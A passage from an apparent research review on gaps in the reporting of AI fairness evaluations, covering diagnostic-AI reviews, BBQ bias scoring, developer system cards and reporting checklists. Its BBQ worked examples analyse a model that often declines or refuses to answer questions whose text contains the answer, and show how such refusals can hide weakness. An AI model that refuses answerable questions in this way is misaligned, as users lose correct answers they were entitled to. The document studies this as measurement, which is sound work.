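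Excluding the 92 publications also raises the other rates. Of the 87 publications that remained, 38 (44%) reported the uncertainty of their group results. The share falls to 38 of 179 (21%) if we add back the 92, which had no group results and so could not report their uncertainty. The 44% figure is the right one for judging how completely authors report a fairness evaluation, while 21% is closer to what a reader would find when looking through papers on bias in diagnosis. Neither shows how often developers of diagnostic AI evaluate fairness, because the search covered only publications that used a term such as "fairness" or "disparity".

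The review also scored secondary publications, such as systematic reviews and tutorials, which often have no model of their own. A tutorial with no decision threshold to report was still scored as failing to report one. If 20 of the 87 publications were secondary and none gave a threshold, the rate among the other 67 would be 46% (31 of 67) instead of 36%. For other items, including secondary publications could raise the rate. A tutorial on fairness metrics will probably define them formally, and if all 20 secondary publications did so, the rate for definitions among the others would be 52% instead of 63%.

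Even some primary studies could not score ten, because some items did not apply to them. A study that did not test a mitigation method had no mitigation effect to report, and a study with one record per patient did not need to keep each patient's images together. An index that marked such items "not applicable" would give a fairer average.

Secondary publications have less effect on the figure for the 46 publications from which Alluhaibi could extract numbers, because only five of the 46 were secondary. Twelve of the 46 met three of the most basic requirements by giving the size of each group, the uncertainty of the results and, where one was needed, the decision threshold. Among the 41 that were not secondary, the share that met all three must be between 7 of 41 (17%) and 12 of 41 (29%), depending on how many of the twelve were secondary.

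The 30% for demographic data means that 26 publications explained where their group labels came from, how they coded them and how many were missing. The figure does not cover the medical labels that record who is ill. The index has no item for those, although problems with labels and annotation made up 19% of the sources of bias that Alluhaibi recorded in the same publications.

### Why five studies could not be pooled

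Alluhaibi wanted to know whether the literature could support an overall estimate of unfairness in diagnostic AI. A meta-analysis produces such an estimate by averaging the results of several studies, with more weight on the precise ones. In its simplest form, this is

$$\hat\theta=\frac{\sum_i w_i\hat\theta_i}{\sum_i w_i},\qquad w_i=\frac{1}{SE_i^2},$$

where $\hat\theta_i$ is the result of study $i$ and $SE_i$ its standard error. The average means something only if all the results measure the same kind of quantity on the same scale.

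Five primary studies of medical images described their measurements clearly enough for Alluhaibi to compare them. Their lead authors are Seyyed-Kalantari, Kurian, Jackson, Yang and Luo.

| Lead author | What the study measured |
|---|---|
| Seyyed-Kalantari (2021) | Share of chest X-rays with a finding that the model labeled "no finding" |
| Kurian (2026) | Differences in true positive rate by sex, age and race, on two chest X-ray datasets |
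| Jackson (2025) | Difference in false negative rate by race, and how much mitigation reduced it |
| Yang (2025) | Differences in false negative rate for many groups and diseases, on five chest X-ray datasets |
| Luo (2025) | Overall accuracy when the researchers introduced seven kinds of bias |

Alluhaibi concluded that these were different estimands and calculated no average.

That was the right decision, but some of the differences are smaller than they look. A gap between groups in false negative rates is the same size as the gap in true positive rates. Seyyed-Kalantari's measure is also a false negative rate if "has any finding" is the positive class. A multilevel model can handle several results from one study. Only Luo's measure is unrelated to gaps between groups.

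Converting the metrics still doesn't make the results comparable. Jackson and Kurian both used MIMIC-CXR, a collection of chest X-rays from one Boston hospital. Jackson's difference in false negative rates by race was about 0.084 before mitigation. Kurian's difference in true positive rates between white and Black patients was 0.281, more than three times as large, so an average of 0.18 would describe neither study. The two teams may have studied different diseases or used different models, thresholds or rules for combining racial groups.

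At least three of the five studies used MIMIC-CXR, so their results partly depend on the same patients. The formula above treats studies as independent, so it would make the average look more precise than it is, even with more consistent definitions.

Alluhaibi treats incompatible estimands and incomplete reporting as separate problems, since even a well-reported study may measure something that no other study does. Still, if these studies had included each group's confusion matrix for every disease, along with the threshold, a meta-analyst could have calculated one shared measure for most of them, at least for the diseases they had in common.

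Mismatches like these are likely to continue in medicine, given that Matos and colleagues found 63 fairness metrics in the clinical literature. The true number is probably higher, because they left out metrics that were described too vaguely to define.

### Comparing fields and years

Wang and Russakovsky found error bars missing in 52% of papers up to about 2021, and Alluhaibi found uncertainty missing in 56% of publications up to 2026. These figures do not show whether reporting has changed, because the first sample covers machine-learning conferences and the second covers medicine. Alluhaibi's sample also begins in 2019, so the two overlap in time, and the review does not break down its rates by year. Wang and Russakovsky counted a paper as missing error bars if even one table lacked them, a strict rule that would probably have failed more of the medical publications.

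Simson and colleagues' check of papers from 2023 doesn't settle the matter either, because the team did not record whether papers reported their targets and features or came with published code. Researchers had partly moved away from the older datasets. Adult's share of all dataset uses fell from 30% to 20% and COMPAS's from 25% to 13%, while Folktables made up 16%. Folktables comes with predefined prediction tasks, so papers may have omitted targets and features less often, but nobody has repeated the count.

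Gulyás-Oldal and colleagues made the only year-by-year comparison in these reviews, testing whether studies of antimicrobial resistance had become more likely to evaluate models on truly external data. The odds rose by an estimated 8% a year, but the 95% interval ran from an 11% fall to a 34% rise. Over the same decade, the number of eligible studies grew from 10 a year to 142. More research on a subject does not necessarily bring better evaluation, although this is not direct evidence about fairness.

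Reviewers in two fields, using different methods, found that around half of fairness publications lacked at least some measure of uncertainty. Missing thresholds and unexplained demographic labels look even more common, but the evidence for both comes from one review of diagnostic AI that is weighted towards chest X-rays and skin images. The figures for missing features and code come from experiments on tabular data that are now at least five years old. None of these rates can be assumed to apply to lending or hiring systems in use, or to developers' reports on language models.

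### Details without a count

None of these reviews measured how often authors leave out the rule for combining group results or the rule for choosing which model to report. Han and colleagues came closest by citing example papers for each rule they listed, but they did not count how many papers use each rule or how many state no rule.

In 37% of the publications that Alluhaibi scored, the authors named a fairness metric without formally defining it. Many of these probably lack the aggregation rule too. It may also be missing from some of the other 63%, since a formal definition of the metric need not include it.

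The text contains no such clue about model selection. Readers can sometimes find the rule in the source code, but Simson and colleagues found no matching code for 61% of experiments, so for those readers have to rely on the paper.

Several other details also lack a general count:

- which version of a dataset the authors used
- how they treated missing values
- which groups they merged or dropped, except in COMPAS, where the handling of race was unclear in 10 of 69 papers
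- how many settings they tried for each method
- how many seeds they used and what the seeds controlled

Reviewers could count how often these details are missing by grading each one as clear, guessable or missing in a sample of recent fairness papers, as Simson and colleagues did for targets and features. A "not applicable" grade would avoid penalizing papers with only two groups for not explaining how they combined several. Reviewers should also record whether each detail was in the paper or only in the code, because a rule that readers can find only by running a program is of little use to most of them.

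## What do fairness reports on general-purpose AI models leave out?

A general-purpose language model takes any text and responds with text, whereas a lender's model takes a borrower's record and returns a score. To test a language model for bias, an evaluator has to write the prompts, decide how to indicate which group a person belongs to, and turn free-form answers into counts. These choices help define what the test measures, so a report that omits them leaves readers unsure what its figures mean.

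### Extra details for models that write text

A prompt can signal a person's group with a label such as "Muslim", a name, or the dialect it is written in, and the choice of signal can change the results. *BBQ* (Parrish, Chen and colleagues, 2021) found that two of the models tested relied on gender stereotypes more often when choosing between names such as "Robert" than between labels such as "man", although most of the questions were nearly identical. One model also responded differently to "Black" and "African American". A report should therefore list the names, labels or dialects used in the prompts.

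Developers often put their own instructions, called a system prompt, before the user's message, and these can change how a model responds. In an example from outside fairness, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports tests of Fable 5.1 in long conversations about suicide and self-harm. The model responded appropriately in 60% of them without a system prompt and in 94% on the claude.ai website, which has one.

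A model's name doesn't always identify what produced the answers. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes independent tests of an earlier model, Claude Fable 5, in which safety filters kept some prompts from reaching it. In Anthropic's apps, Claude Opus 4.8 answered these prompts instead. Anthropic's coding tool recorded the switch in a separate log, not in the answer. Programmers who used the model directly got a refusal, and evaluators had to either retry with Opus 4.8 or count the task as failed.

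Models also generate text partly at random, so a repeated test can give different answers even without retraining. A setting called temperature controls the amount of randomness, and other settings limit the length of the answer or let the model reason before it replies. Scoring methods also vary. Parrish and colleagues checked whether the output matched one of the listed options, while Anthropic uses a Claude model to grade Claude's answers to political questions. A report should describe the scoring method and name the version of any model used as a grader.

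### The Bias Benchmark for Question Answering

Parrish and colleagues created the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ), which developers still use. It has 58,492 multiple-choice questions about documented stereotypes in nine categories, such as age, religion and disability, plus two intersectional categories.

In one BBQ example, a 78-year-old and a 22-year-old organize a book club, and the question is who was forgetful. The ambiguous version gives no other information, so the correct answer is "unknown". The disambiguated version adds that the 22-year-old could not remember some members' names, which makes that person the correct answer. BBQ also asks who was *not* forgetful. Without this question, an evaluator couldn't tell a stereotype about memory from a general tendency to pick the older person.

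The evaluator calculates accuracy separately for the two versions, and then a bias score. For disambiguated questions, this is

$$s_{\text{DIS}}=2\,\frac{n_{\text{biased}}}{n_{\text{named}}}-1.$$

Here $n_{\text{named}}$ is the number of answers that pick one of the two people, and $n_{\text{biased}}$ is the number of those that fit the stereotype. The score is 1 if every such answer fits the stereotype and −1 if every one contradicts it. The correct answer fits the stereotype in half of the disambiguated questions, so a perfect model scores 0.

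For ambiguous questions, the evaluator calculates the same ratio from the ambiguous answers and multiplies it by the share of wrong answers:

$$s_{\text{AMB}}=(1-\text{accuracy}_{\text{AMB}})\left(2\,\frac{n_{\text{biased}}}{n_{\text{named}}}-1\right).$$

The multiplication reflects the view that biased answers do more harm if they are more frequent.

### A model that often declines to answer

Suppose an evaluator gives two models 100 questions of each kind. One often declines to pick a person, and the other guesses readily.

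| | Cautious model | Eager model |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous: "unknown" (correct) | 98 | 60 |
| Ambiguous: answer fits the stereotype | 2 | 25 |
| Ambiguous: answer contradicts the stereotype | 0 | 15 |
| Disambiguated: correct person | 60 | 98 |
| Disambiguated: "unknown" | 40 | 0 |
| Disambiguated: wrong person | 0 | 2 |
| **Accuracy, ambiguous** | 98% | 60% |
| **Accuracy, disambiguated** | 60% | 98% |
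| **Accuracy, all questions** | 79% | 79% |

The two models have the same overall accuracy but fail in opposite ways. If a developer published only the results on ambiguous questions, the cautious model would look excellent, with a bias score of 0.02 against 0.10 for the eager model.

The cautious model does badly when the text contains the answer. Suppose 24 of its 60 correct answers fit the stereotype and 36 contradict it. Its disambiguated bias score is then $2\times24/60-1=-0.20$, because it declined more often when the correct answer fit the stereotype. If both of the eager model's wrong answers fit the stereotype, its score is only 0.04. The cautious model is probably the greater concern for someone who wants a model to extract facts from medical records.

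A model that always answers "unknown" would score perfectly on ambiguous questions and get every disambiguated one wrong. Its disambiguated bias score would be undefined because the formula would divide by zero. *MASCRDM* (2026), a paper on reducing compliance risks in model training, avoids this by replacing a zero denominator with 1. This gives the model a score of −100 on a scale from −100 to 100, which indicates the strongest possible bias against stereotypes, even though it never chose a person in any answer.

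### One benchmark, several formulas

The original paper's formula for ambiguous questions is easy to misread. It is printed as $(1-\text{accuracy})\,s_{\text{DIS}}$, although the text explains that the two scores are calculated separately. A reader who multiplied by the actual disambiguated score would give the eager model $0.40\times0.04=0.016$ instead of 0.10. *PakBBQ* (2025), a version for Pakistan, reprints the formula in the same form. *Do Multilingual Large Language Models Mitigate Stereotype Bias?* (2024) describes scaling by "overall accuracy". If that means accuracy across both kinds of question, the eager model gets about 0.05.

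*BharatBBQ* (2025), a version for India, subtracts the number of anti-stereotypical answers from the number of stereotypical ones and divides by the number of ambiguous questions. For the eager model this gives $(25-15)/100=0.10$, the same as the original formula. The two formulas always give the same result if every answer is one of the three listed options.

They can disagree when a model refuses to answer. Given 100 ambiguous questions, another model might answer "unknown" to 70, give 8 stereotypical and 2 anti-stereotypical answers, and refuse to discuss the other 20.

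| How the evaluator treats refusals | Accuracy | Bias score, original formula | Bias score, *BharatBBQ* formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| As "unknown" | 90% | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| As wrong answers | 70% | 0.18 | 0.06 |
| Leaves them out | 87.5% | 0.075 | 0.075 |

Under the original formula, how an evaluator handles refusals can triple the bias score. It can also hide the cautious model's weakness. If that model had refused in its own words instead of choosing "unknown", leaving out its 40 refusals would raise its disambiguated accuracy from 60% to 100%.

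Parrish and colleagues excluded answers that matched none of the options, which removed only three answers. With a chat model that refuses more often, the same rule could remove a large part of the test. Other researchers change the accuracy measure; *Beyond Bias Scores* (2025), for instance, replaces accuracy with F1. A report that gives "BBQ accuracy" and "BBQ bias" should therefore include the formulas and the number of answers of each kind.

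### What a good score can hide

Even a carefully reported BBQ score has a narrow scope. Parrish and colleagues warn that a score near zero does not prove a model unbiased, because each category rests on a small set of templates about stereotypes in the English-speaking United States. Averages can also hide strong effects on individual templates. On one template, a model named the obese student as the sloppy one in 80.1% of cases and never named the other student. When categories are averaged together, a positive score in one can cancel a negative score in another.

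BBQ tests whether a model's answers rely on stereotypes about people described in a text. Measuring whether the model helps users from different groups equally well requires separate tests, which are closer to the error-rate comparisons in the rest of fairness research.

### A developer's results, item by item

Anthropic's September 2026 card gives these BBQ results, in percent. The last column is a calculation from the published figures.

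| Model | Accuracy, ambiguous | Accuracy, disambiguated | Bias, ambiguous | Bias, disambiguated | Implied accuracy difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 100 | 89.9 | 0.03 | −0.91 | −1.6 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100 | 82.1 | 0.02 | −2.00 | −3.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 98.6 | 72.4 | 0.55 | 1.77 | 2.6 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 99.9 | 84.1 | 0.10 | −1.84 | −3.1 |

The models resemble the cautious one. All are nearly perfect on ambiguous questions, but Sonnet 5 fails more than a quarter of the questions whose text contains the answer. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing both figures.

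The last column shows how much more accurate a model is when the correct answer fits a stereotype than when it contradicts one. If the model's only mistake is to answer "unknown", this difference equals $2\times\text{accuracy}\times s_{\text{DIS}}$. Opus 5's bias score of −2.00% would then correspond to a difference of 3.3 points. The models that Parrish and colleagues tested in 2021 had an average difference of up to 3.4 points in the other direction, so a seemingly tiny bias score can correspond to a difference that researchers have considered large enough to report.

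Dividing Sonnet 5's bias score on ambiguous questions (0.55) by its error rate (1.4) gives 0.39. If all its wrong answers named a person, this means about 70% of them fit a stereotype, compared with 56% to 77% for the 2021 models. Sonnet 5 seems to lean towards stereotypes about as much as those models when it guesses, but it guesses far less often.

The card's bias section also covers political even-handedness. That test isn't about protected attributes, but its description is more complete in several respects:

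| Item | BBQ | Political even-handedness |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the test | Not given | 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics |
| System prompt | None | Results with and without one |
| Reasoning before the answer | Off if the model allows it, otherwise on | Not given |
| Temperature | Not given | Not given |
| Scoring | Not given | A Claude model grades the answers |
| Refusals | Not given | Reported as a separate measure |

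The BBQ section also describes the bias score only in words. It gives no results for separate categories and no margins of error, although several other safety results in the card have them. Readers can't tell how the models did on race or disability, or whether the questions with names were included. Because of the rule for reasoning, models in the same table may have been tested under different settings, and the table doesn't show which settings were used for each model.

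The card does disclose that Anthropic changed its test infrastructure, so results for older models differ slightly from those in earlier cards. Without that warning, readers comparing figures across cards could mistake a change in the test for a change in a model.

Version numbers matter because such results go out of date quickly. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 appeared three weeks later. Its summary groups bias with misuse and user wellbeing and describes the results as broadly comparable to those of Opus 5. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), another upgrade followed on November 9.

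### How developers compare

The broadest comparison across developers comes from Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, which appeared at ICML in 2026. They examined 186 reports that developers published with their models and 248 later sources, of which 211 came entirely from third parties. They scored how much detail each source gave on seven subjects:

- 0: no evaluation
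- 1: a vague mention
- 2: concrete results with little about the method
- 3: enough detail to understand the result in context

Two of the subjects concern fairness. "Bias" covers stereotypes and other harmful associations, and "disparate performance" covers how well a model works for different groups. These are the average scores for release reports from some well-known developers, based on searches between July and October 2025:

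| Developer | Bias | Disparate performance |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 2.00 | 1.33 |
| Cohere | 1.83 | 2.00 |
| Meta | 1.50 | 0.75 |
| OpenAI | 1.47 | 1.18 |
| Anthropic | 1.22 | 0.67 |
| DeepSeek | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Mistral | 0.27 | 1.36 |

The averages include old models, so they don't rank the developers' current reports. They also measure detail, not quality.

Across all seven subjects, developers' own reports averaged 0.77 and third-party evaluations averaged 2.64. Part of this difference comes from how the researchers found the sources. They searched for third-party papers and leaderboards that evaluated models on each subject, so nearly all of these had results to report, while a release report could score 0. The comparison shows that readers will usually find more detail in independent work when it exists. Third parties mostly tested popular models, especially American ones, so such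 work may not exist for other models.

Reuel and colleagues also found that reporting on bias had declined. Combining their quarterly averages into years, weighted by the number of reports, gives this picture:

| Year | Release reports | Bias | Disparate performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 17 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| 2023 | 38 | 0.87 | 0.61 |
| 2024 | 74 | 0.58 | 0.74 |
| 2025, to September | 47 | 0.57 | 0.68 |

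The decline in bias reporting was uneven. The average fell from 0.91 in the first half of 2024 to 0.32 in the second half. It reached 1.09 in the third quarter of 2025, the highest in over two years, but that quarter had only 11 reports. Disparate performance shows no clear trend after 2022.

A changing mix of developers could explain some of the fall, since the yearly average drops when more companies that report little release models. But reporting also declined across successive models from the same developer. Meta reported bias evaluations in detail for its early models OPT, LLaMA 1 and LLaMA 2, but mentioned them only vaguely for its most recent release in the study. Google and Anthropic showed similar declines.

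### Why developers report so little

Reuel and colleagues interviewed ten people from for-profit and non-profit developers in September 2025. One person at a for-profit developer said that bias was not a priority and that, given the political climate, "it's something we downplay". The same person said that evaluations are often run only if they help a product's adoption, affect business metrics or are required by regulation. Another said that companies worry more about toxic output because it threatens their reputation more directly than bias does.

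Other interviewees gave practical reasons. One thought bias depended so much on context that no evaluations existed for it, and another described a shortage of staff. A shared test would help a small team that doesn't know how to measure bias, but would do little for a company that would rather not publish the results. Ten anonymous interviews can't show which reason is more common, but the developers' earlier reports show that at least some were able to publish more than they later did.

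### A standard record for each result

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026), by many of the same researchers, proposes a way to make scattered results easier to compare. It combines existing databases of test results, benchmark descriptions and model information into one record, so developers do not have to fill in another form.

The record replaces "model, benchmark, score" with a path of up to five levels: a family of benchmarks, a composite index if there is one, the benchmark, a part of the benchmark, and the metric. A BBQ figure might appear as "BBQ, ambiguous questions, bias score", to distinguish it from accuracy on disambiguated questions. The system also matches different names for the same model, such as "gpt-4" and "OpenAI GPT-4".

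Each record includes four kinds of notice, which show whether basic settings are missing, how completely the benchmark is documented, whether the developer or someone else reported the result, and whether results from different setups or sources differ. The system doesn't give grades or set a pass mark.

The analysis covered about 102,000 results from 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks of all kinds, not only fairness tests. Of 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric, 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting. Temperature was missing from 93.9% and the limit on answer length from 95.6%. For 180 pairs of model and benchmark that both developers and third parties had reported, the developers' records contained none of the basic settings, while third parties' records contained 16.6% of them on average. Some of these gaps may come from the databases, since someone copying a score from a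 long PDF can leave out the settings described there.

Independent confirmation was also rare. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported results. In 94 of the 181 cases where several organizations had reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than the system's 5% threshold.

The minimum requirements are too weak for fairness results. An ordinary benchmark result passes the reproducibility check if it states the temperature and the answer limit, so a BBQ score could pass even if the report omits the system prompt and refusals. The 5% threshold also ignores sampling uncertainty. If it means five percentage points, two organizations could report opposite bias scores of −2% and +2% for the same model without triggering a warning. The team lets outsiders propose new fields. For BBQ, the most useful addition would be the number of stereotypical, anti-stereotypical,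 "unknown" and refused answers in each category, with ambiguous and disambiguated questions counted separately.

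## What do existing reporting checklists ask for?

Most of the details that fairness papers leave out already appear on at least one published checklist, but no checklist covers them all. Of the seven compared here, two are for fairness evaluations, two are for machine-learning research in general, and three are for documenting models, medical predictions or health data.

### Checklists written for fairness evaluations

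Han and colleagues, a team of three, offer a five-item checklist as a recommendation to other researchers. They modelled it on a 2019 reproducibility checklist by Dodge and colleagues. A paper should give:

- statistics of the dataset, for example a table of the joint distribution of outcomes and groups, and the size of each partition
- the metric, such as the true positive rate
- the unit for combining groups (score, gap, ratio or something else)
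- the function that combines groups, and the reason for choosing it
- the function that combines classes, and the reason for choosing it

Readers can use the first item to work out how many people each rate depends on. If the lender's test set had 2,000 borrowers and 1% of them were group D members who repaid, D's true positive rate would come from 20 people. But the checklist gives the joint distribution only as an example, so authors could meet the item with less informative statistics.

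None of the five items covers model selection, although much of the paper is about it. The team may have left it out because they hoped that comparing whole trade-off curves would make a selection rule unnecessary, but the curves still depend on the set of candidate models.

Tomar, working alone, drew up the Audit Disclosure Standard from five cases in which a published rate changed its meaning once the missing context was added. It has nine fields:

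| Question | What the audit report should state |
|---|---|
| What did the audit compare? | 1. Every mitigation method that the rule could have chosen, including near-equivalents |
| | 2. The selection rule, eligibility filter, accuracy tolerance and tie-breaker |
| | 3. Which candidates make identical predictions |
| What is that comparison worth? | 4. The same rate recomputed across seeds, with all labels present |
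| | 5. How many protected labels were actually available, and how many records were unknown |
| | 6. Whether labels were missing at random or more often for some groups, and for which |
| Who bears the cost? | 7. Demographic parity and equalized odds differences for intersectional groups, next to those for single attributes |
| | 8. The lowest accuracy of any retained group, next to overall accuracy |
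| | 9. Which group is worst off, and how often this changes |

Tomar knows of no other standard that includes fields 3, 4 and 9. The extra work is small, since an auditor only needs to do one rerun with a different seed, record how labels went missing, and apply existing metrics to more groups. However, Tomar has not yet tested the standard with the regulators and buyers it is meant to help.

The standard also names metrics but doesn't require their formulas. Tomar's own paper defines its equalized odds number as the larger of two differences, but another auditor could report the average of the two in field 7 without saying so.

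### General checklists

NeurIPS requires a checklist with every paper. Dozens of researchers, along with experts in AI ethics, contributed to the original version, which borrowed ideas and in some cases exact wording from earlier documents (NeurIPS, 2021). The 2026 version has 16 questions, and the conference rejects papers without a checklist before review. Authors may answer "No" if they give a proper justification, and this is generally not a reason for rejection. They may also answer "N/A", which can mean either that a question doesn't apply or that the information isn't available. Readers can only use the short justification beside the answer to tell which one was meant.

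Only the guidance for two of the questions mentions fairness. Under limitations, authors should discuss, where applicable, how far their approach falls short on privacy and fairness. The guidance on broader impacts includes unfair decisions about specific groups as an example of a possible harm.

Another question asks for all the training and test details needed to understand the results. Its examples are data splits, hyperparameters, how the authors chose them, and the optimizer. They don't include the groups or the decision threshold, though a careful fairness researcher would take the question to cover both. The guidance on computing also tells authors to disclose whether the project needed more computing than the reported experiments, such as for failed attempts. This is the closest the checklist comes to asking how many candidates a team tried.

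REFORMS is for scientific studies that use machine learning, in any field. According to the project's page, *REFORMS*, 19 researchers from computer science, mathematics, social science and health research agreed on it after a workshop on reproducibility. The 32 items are in a form by Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues, in *REFORMS checklist template*. Several of them cover choices that can change a fairness result:

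- which samples the authors excluded, and why (4a)
- every transformation from the raw data to the form used in the model (4c)
- how the authors selected the reported model (5d)
- which hyperparameter values they considered, and why that range is reasonable (5e)
- whether the baselines are appropriate (5f)
- every metric used to assess and compare models (7a)
- estimates of uncertainty, and how the authors calculated them (7b)

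In the first item, researchers report the population that their scientific claim is about, which is part of the estimand. The project's page cites Lundberg and colleagues, who found that none of the quantitative papers in a top sociology journal in 2018 reported their estimands in enough detail.

The checklist has no item for results by protected group. It covers the percentage of missing data by outcome class, but not by race or sex. The team's sample of a completed checklist is for the 2019 study of racial bias in predictions of patients' health needs. Researchers could complete the checklist equally well for a study of the same algorithm that never mentioned race.

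REFORMS is voluntary. Kapoor and colleagues suggest that authors and referees decide which items are relevant, though journals can require the form.

### Documents that ask for results by group

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed the model card, a one- to two-page summary that accompanies a trained model. The card has nine sections, which *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022) also lists. The metrics section has prompts for performance measures, decision thresholds and "variation approaches". The evaluation data section has a prompt for preprocessing, and the results section has prompts for figures for single groups and for intersectional groups.

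Mitchell and colleagues justify asking for intersectional results with a real case of what Kearns and colleagues call fairness gerrymandering. In a failed 1976 lawsuit, judges found that because General Motors hired many women and many Black people, it could not have discriminated against Black women. But the women it hired were white secretaries, and the Black workers were men in factory jobs.

For race and gender, Mitchell and colleagues recommend labels that people chose for themselves, or labels clearly marked as someone else's perception. They leave details such as who annotated the data to the dataset's own documentation. They let developers adapt the sections to their model and do not expect them to reveal proprietary training techniques.

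TRIPOD+AI covers studies that develop or test a model for predicting a patient's diagnosis or outcome. *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) describes how a steering group drew up 65 candidate items from earlier guidelines and reviews. The group then used the Delphi method, in which experts vote anonymously over several rounds and see the earlier results. Two hundred people answered the second survey, and a meeting of researchers, patients and others settled the disputed items. The final checklist has 27 items with 52 parts. The items are minimum recommendations, and the team encourages journals to enforce them.

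Unlike its 2015 predecessor, TRIPOD+AI refers to fairness throughout. These are the parts that bear most directly on a fairness result:

- whether data preparation was similar across sociodemographic groups (7)
- whether the method of assessing the outcome was consistent across these groups (8a)
- reasons for omitting any data (11)
- any approaches used to address fairness, and why (14)
- how the authors identified the thresholds for any classification (15)
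- participants' characteristics, the number of outcome events and the amount of missing data, with any differences across key demographic groups (20b)
- performance with confidence intervals, "including for any key subgroups" (23a)

The threshold item in TRIPOD+AI applies only to studies that develop a model, so a hospital that tests someone else's model for fairness could follow the checklist without stating the threshold it used.

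STANDING Together covers the health data behind such models. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* (Alderman, Palmer and colleagues, 2024) presents 29 recommendations, 18 for people who create datasets and 11 for people who use them. More than 350 people from 58 countries contributed. The process included three online Delphi surveys and a two-day meeting, where an item needed 70% of the votes to stay.

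Its questions about group labels are the most thorough of the seven. Dataset creators should explain how they recorded people's attributes, whether they "coded, condensed, derived, or modified" them, and what proportion were "unknown", "other" or "prefer not to say" (1.2b). They should also name any groups known to be missing (1.2a) and describe differences in missing data between groups (1.3c).

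Developers should identify groups at risk in advance (2.2a), report performance for each (2.2d), and then look for problems in other groups (2.2e). Readers can then tell planned comparisons from exploratory ones. If developers used a method to change performance across groups, they should say whether and how they set thresholds and whether these differed by group (2.2f).

Alderman and colleagues intend the recommendations to prompt inquiry, not to serve as a checklist. Funders and regulators may make them compulsory. Anyone who cannot meet a recommendation should say so and explain why.

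### Item by item

In this table, "required" means an item asks for the detail, even if the document is voluntary. "Mentioned" means the detail appears only as an example or in an explanation, or the document asks for only part of it. A broad request such as "all test details" doesn't count. If a document asks for uncertainty but lets authors choose the source, both sampling uncertainty and seed variation count as mentioned.

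| Detail | Han and colleagues | Model cards | REFORMS | NeurIPS | TRIPOD+AI | STANDING Together | Tomar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protected attributes and their provenance | Mentioned | Mentioned | Omitted | Omitted | Mentioned | Required | Mentioned |
| Exclusions and group counts | Mentioned | Mentioned | Mentioned | Omitted | Required | Required | Mentioned |
| Data preparation | Omitted | Required | Required | Mentioned | Required | Required | Omitted |
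| Decision threshold | Omitted | Required | Omitted | Omitted | Required for new models | Mentioned | Omitted |
| Metric | Required | Required | Required | Omitted | Required | Mentioned | Required |
| Aggregation | Required | Omitted | Omitted | Omitted | Omitted | Omitted | Mentioned |
| Candidate set and selection rule | Omitted | Omitted | Required | Mentioned | Mentioned | Omitted | Required |
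| Sampling uncertainty | Omitted | Mentioned | Mentioned | Mentioned | Required, by group | Mentioned, by group | Omitted |
| Seed variation | Omitted | Mentioned | Mentioned | Mentioned | Omitted | Omitted | Required |
| Intersectional results | Omitted | Required | Omitted | Omitted | Omitted | Mentioned | Required |

Some of these marks are judgment calls. For example, TRIPOD+AI gets "required" for exclusions because it asks why any data were omitted, but it does not specifically ask whether the authors merged small groups.

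None of the documents requires more than five of the ten details. The NeurIPS checklist is the only one enforced by its makers, and by this strict standard it requires none of the ten details.

Each of the ten details is required by at least one document, but researchers writing a paper on a new model would need four documents to cover them all: those by Han and colleagues and by Tomar, plus TRIPOD+AI and STANDING Together. Each of the four requires a detail that no other document does. Together they have 95 items and parts, many of them unrelated to fairness.

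Neither of the two fairness checklists fully covers both aggregation and model selection. A team can follow the five items from Han and colleagues and still train 100 models and report the one that looks fairest. Tomar's standard requires a team to disclose its selection rule, but not the formula it used to calculate equalized odds.

### Error bars, but not by group

The general checklists ask for error bars, but not by group. The NeurIPS guidance is otherwise good. It asks authors to state which source of variation the error bars capture, how they were calculated, and whether they show a standard deviation or a standard error. The requirement covers at least the experiments that support a paper's main claims, so a paper that claims to improve fairness should report error bars for its fairness metric.

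But authors may choose which source of variation their error bars measure. The lender could answer "Yes" with an error bar across five training seeds and never report the sampling uncertainty of group D's rate.

The question has also become less specific about seeds. *standard error of what now* (Recht, 2025) traces its wording. In 2021 it asked about error bars and gave the random seed as an example. In 2023 the organizers added "other information about the statistical significance" as an alternative. The 2026 question names no source of variation, but the guidance lists initialization and the train–test split among its examples.

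REFORMS asks for an uncertainty estimate for every performance metric, but a paper that reports only overall accuracy can meet this request with one interval. Of the seven documents, only TRIPOD+AI has an item that requires confidence intervals for groups. STANDING Together also calls for them, but only in the explanation of its recommendation.

Tomar's standard, by contrast, requires a rerun with different seeds but not confidence intervals, although Tomar's paper reports them for its main results.

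### Why the same gaps recur

Each document mainly addresses the problems its writers had studied. Han and colleagues had surveyed aggregation methods, Tomar had found audit rates that were misleading without a baseline, and the REFORMS team had studied why results fail to replicate. The NeurIPS checklist must also suit purely theoretical papers, so it can't cover any one subject in depth.

The checklists are also partly based on one another. NeurIPS drew on model cards and an earlier reproducibility checklist. ACL Rolling Review, which handles peer review for language-processing conferences, based its checklist largely on the 2021 NeurIPS version and the one by Dodge and colleagues. Borrowing saves work and gives authors familiar questions, but later checklists can easily repeat the original's omissions.

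Another reason for the gap on aggregation is that Model cards, TRIPOD+AI and STANDING Together ask for each group's performance rather than a single fairness number, so they have less need for a rule for combining groups. The gap matters when a paper also summarizes the group results in one number, as papers on mitigation methods usually do.

Generative models are another gap in existing checklists. Collins and colleagues did not consider large language models when they developed TRIPOD+AI. *Position* (2026), a paper on fairness in generative models, proposes a "Fairness Card" as a minimum standard for these models. Authors who offer a fairness claim as evidence of improvement would have to disclose their main evaluation choices, though academic papers would need only a light version. A paper that makes no fairness claim would not need a card.

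### One paper under two checklists

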